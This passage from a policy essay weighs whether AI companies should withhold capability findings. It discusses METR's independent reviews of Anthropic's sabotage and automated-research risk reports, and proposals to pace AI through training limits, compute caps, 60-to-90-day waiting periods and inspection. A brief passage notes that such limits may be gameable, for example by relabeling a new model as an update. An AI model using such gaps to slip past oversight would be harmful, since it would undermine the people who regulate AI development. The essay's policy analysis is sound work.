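Defenders of withholding can reply that a company's mixed motives do not make its stated reason false. Publishing a method could bring dangerous AI closer even if the company also profits from keeping it secret. Similarly, a medicine can be harmful even if the drug company withdrew it to avoid lawsuits.

A company that profits from withholding research may still be right that publishing it is dangerous. But its financial interest gives outsiders good reason to ask for independent evidence when they have only the company's word for the danger.

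An independent reviewer could supply some of that evidence without publishing the finding. The US Food and Drug Administration routinely does something similar when it examines a company's manufacturing methods before approving a medicine but keeps the company's trade secrets confidential.

METR has done similar work with less authority. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts in October 2025 for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare what it knew with what the public would see. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the company's February 2026 risk report. METR tried to mark which conclusions relied on non-public evidence. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected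 Anthropic to make to the public report.

In these reviews, METR was mainly assessing the risk from Anthropic's models. Judging whether a company is right to withhold a capability finding would require different evidence. A reviewer could examine the company's measurements of how much computing power a method saves. The company could also give the reviewer a record of which findings it published or withheld, including those with little commercial value. If it withheld only the findings that made money, the reviewer would have grounds to doubt its stated reason.

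The reviewer would also need to know whether rivals already had the finding, because if they did, withholding it would delay them very little. An evaluator that has worked with several companies is in the best position to judge this, and METR has evaluated models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Reuters, one of the measures under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two companies were withholding the same finding.

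Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation also cannot force it to show them what it wants to withhold. Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data. Mowshowitz regretted the redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and he endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators read the full report without the company's permission, and Anthropic would not have to share the same information with its rivals.

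## Can AI development be slowed while the science stays open?

Withholding findings slows AI progress indirectly, by keeping other developers from using them. A government could instead limit the work itself and leave researchers free to publish what they find. It could restrict which models companies train, how much computing power they use, or how far they let AI systems do the research. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, defines pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities. He thinks the biggest question about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

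### What a government could limit

A limit on training runs would stop a company from starting or finishing a run until it met some condition. Amodei proposed one in November 2026. According to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), on the Greek technology news site InfoCom, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. An inspector would need to know about the run in advance, test partly trained versions of the model and examine the safeguards.

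A limit on computing power would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training an ordinary transformer takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An inspector can check that figure against the hardware. If a company uses 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run should take about 17 days. If the chips were busy for 50 days, the company either did a larger training run or used the chips for something else, which it would need to explain.

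The inspector also has to know the architecture. In a looped model, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, some layers process the same data several times. If a company ran every layer three times, training with the same number of parameters on the same text would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who assumed an ordinary transformer would underestimate that total by two-thirds.

Amodei suggested limiting automated research by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of work at the old pace, and help from the new model doubles that pace. Without a wait, the work takes 90 days. With a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days' worth of work during the wait and the remaining 120 days' worth in the next 60 days, so it finishes after 120 days.

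If the new model multiplies the pace of research by *s*, and the work is not finished before the wait ends, a wait of *w* days delays the work by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The 60-day wait adds 30 days when *s* is 2. When *s* is 10, it adds 54 days, so a job that would take 18 days with the new model takes 72. The rule therefore delays work most where AI has sped up research most, which is the case that worries its supporters. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would delay its work by only a week if its new model doubled the pace.

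Checking this rule is harder than counting chips, because an inspector has to know what the company's AI agents were working on. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit was SALT, the American and Soviet agreements on missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where it is answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to work inside the company or see its records.

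### What the advocates of pacing ask for

On 28 July 2026, four days after Jensen Huang shared the open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories, who included Amodei, Sutskever and Pachocki, wrote that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

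The open letter from frontier lab employees does not mention research papers and does not yet call for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, pointed out that the signatories wanted to prepare mechanisms for future coordination. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued for an international effort on the grounds that no company or country can slow AI down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same point about individual laboratories.

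OpenAI and Google had signed the open-weights letter a few days before their employees signed this one. The two requests are compatible if governments slow training and automated research without restricting publication, although neither would require companies to publish their methods.

Amodei set out a plan in September. He had thought that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that safety researchers could use an extra year or two well. As Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps:

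- Every frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need an exemption from antitrust law, according to The New Indian Express.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The newspaper describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

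None of these steps requires anyone to withhold findings. But Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express lists stronger protection against model theft and distillation among the measures he supported.

Amodei made secrecy about methods explicit in his proposals for legislation, published on 30 November. InfoCom reports that they include protecting confidential algorithmic information as well as model weights. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a conservative American blog, summarises a requirement to test how well companies guard their algorithmic secrets. A company could presumably still choose to publish a method. But Amodei's reasoning depends on the race argument, since he thinks a lead over China gives American companies room to be careful, and published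 methods would shrink that lead.

Amodei (2026) treats safety research differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that other companies could adopt technical safety innovations once someone published them. His plan for the whole industry therefore resembles Anthropic's own publication policy.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. This is a clearer sacrifice than keeping a paper secret, because the company delayed its own product. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but wanted a weaker restraint. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outsiders would then lose access, but a company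 could still use its best model to build the next one, so AI research might not slow at all.

### Inspection and publication

Companies are more likely to accept limits if they can tell whether rivals are keeping to them. People who want slower development therefore have a reason to favour disclosure, though inspectors can read training plans and chip records without publishing them. Under Amodei's proposals, as HotAir summarises them, companies would share sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators but would not necessarily publish it.

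Publishing the methods would still make inspection easier. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators the promised full access, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. If rivals already knew how a company trained its models, the company would have less reason to keep evaluators away from its training runs.

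Inspection also depends on general knowledge about how AI progress happens, because a regulator that sets a threshold has to predict what a model trained with a given amount of computing power could do. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, notes that companies disclose very little about the science of AI development, whether their models are open or closed. It suggests transparency about the science of general AI progress and about how far each company has automated its research. Some of that information would also help rivals, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report.

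The institute also asked Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, so taxpayers would pay for some of the oversight and companies for the rest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply, and that pacing would therefore protect them from newcomers. This objection is fair for fixed costs such as audits and paperwork, but a cap on the largest training runs has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while smaller companies catch up.

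### Lambert on measuring the frontier

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and objected to Anthropic's filters on Fable 5, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier. He argued this in September on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. According to the episode summary, he still thought pacing was better than a pause. He was not arguing from a fear of extinction, and called it a very big jump from AI hacking a bank to AI ending humanity. He expected a few years of undocumented cyber incidents, which he hoped would do little damage.

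Amodei's rule linking capabilities to safeguards requires someone to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, which would be hard if Lambert is right about measurement. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's private data, was very uncertain how much the company's progress had sped up.

A government could avoid some of this by limiting inputs, such as chips or days, which are easier to count. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei conceded such limits may be "gameable". For instance, a company might describe a new model as an update to an old one to escape the waiting period. Someone would then have to judge how much more capable the new version was.

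### Could open findings undo a cap on computing power?

A cap on computing power also loosens whenever someone finds a way to train equally capable models with less of it, and publication makes that method available to every developer. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. After three years at that rate, an unchanged cap would allow training equivalent to about 23 times the original computing power. To keep the same limit on capability, a regulator would have to halve the cap every eight months.

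Keeping a more efficient training method secret would not preserve the cap, because the company that finds the method can still use it. Suppose five companies all train at the cap and one finds a method that needs half the resources. That company can now do the equivalent of training at twice the cap. Publishing the method would not, at least at first, raise the capability of the best model anyone can build, but it would let the other four companies build that model too and start looking for the next saving sooner. However, the regulator would also learn from the paper that the cap has become too generous, which a secretive company might never disclose.

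Publication weakens the cap more when developers are too small to inspect. Suppose a government inspects only training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If a published method cuts the compute needed tenfold, a group can train a model below the threshold that used to require an inspected run. The government could lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but it would then have to inspect many more groups, eventually including universities if the compute needed kept falling.

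An advocate of open science could therefore accept a cap that falls over time, or prefer the 60-day waiting period, which more efficient training methods would not shorten. Companies could also report their efficiency gains to the regulator confidentially. They might be reluctant, because a cap makes each gain more valuable, giving them a stronger commercial reason to hide it.

### Delay, review and limited access

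Somebody worried about methods that make training cheaper might want to publish them late or share them with only some people. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, described such choices in terms of what researchers release, when, and to whom. They were writing about misuse, but their explanation of why people disagree also applies to acceleration hazard. People disagree about how the risk of publishing compares with the risk of concentrating power, whether withholding works if another group will release the same thing, and whether much more dangerous systems are near enough to justify new rules now.

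One argument for delay, borrowed from computer security, applies poorly to AI training methods. A researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet while the software's owner repairs it. There is nothing to repair in response to a cheaper training method, so delaying its publication is useful only if developers use the time to do more safety work.

#### Delayed publication

A fixed delay partly answers the complaints about checking and sharing, because outsiders eventually get the finding. It does less to answer the complaint about concentration. Suppose an advance requires five steps, each of which takes six months and builds on the one before. If five groups take one step each and publish at once, they finish in 30 months. If each group waits six months before publishing, the four waits between steps add 24 months, and they finish in 54. A company that takes all five steps itself still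 finishes in 30. A delay therefore slows researchers who rely on one another's papers much more than it slows a company that can do everything internally.

Delaying publication also hurts junior researchers, since a rival may publish first and get the credit. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, noted that researchers had no way to register an insight without publishing it in full. The French Academy of Sciences long ago dealt with this by accepting sealed letters, which an author could later open to prove priority. Today an author could publish a digital fingerprint of the paper to prove that the file existed on that date without revealing its contents.

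The Partnership also suggested waiting to publish until a certain event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. This works well for acceleration hazard, because by then keeping the work secret achieves very little. But the first group has to know what its rivals are about to publish.

#### Review before publication

Independent review can address the objection that a company judges its own case. It doesn't settle where to draw the line, since a reviewer has no better way than the company to measure how many months a method saves. Review also reveals the secret to the reviewer, and the Partnership proposed a shared pool of experts bound by non-disclosure agreements. It warned that a standard of thorough internal review would put small organisations at a disadvantage. It suggested clearing low-risk papers quickly, which would help small groups only if most capability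 papers counted as low-risk.

The Partnership on AI published six recommendations in 2021 for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Conferences have adopted practices similar to some of them. NeurIPS had already required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020. It later moved the question into its checklist, and it sends papers that reviewers flag to ethics reviewers. But under its guidelines, authors needn't mention that a generic training algorithm could help people train harmful models faster. Most capability findings therefore pass review without anyone considering whether they would speed up AI development. The shared pool of experts does not seem to have become normal practice.

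#### Structured access

Structured access means letting chosen outsiders study or use a model or method under set conditions, without releasing it to everyone. Toby Shevlane argued for it in 2022, proposing that developers keep a model on their own computers and let people use it through an online interface. The developer can then block dangerous uses and prevent people from copying or altering the model. He thought the debate about publication had focused too much on which information to release, when software is also a tool that people can use remotely.

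Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse. His proposal does less to prevent acceleration, because a rival can use an interface for its own AI research. For safety researchers, the value of access depends on whether the interface shows a model's internal activity or only its answers. University researchers can't learn how to train such a model from either kind of interface, so the complaint about concentrated knowledge still applies.

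A company could offer something similar for a secret training method. An outsider would choose the data and the size of the model, and the company would train one model with its method and another without it. The outsider could then test both models to judge whether the method halves the cost, without learning how it works. That would answer much of the complaint about checking, though the outsider would have to trust the company to report the computing power honestly, or bring an inspector. The company would pay for the training runs, and researchers would have to apply, wait and accept its terms. A public panel could choose among the applicants, as panels of astronomers allocate telescope time, so that the company could not turn away its critics.
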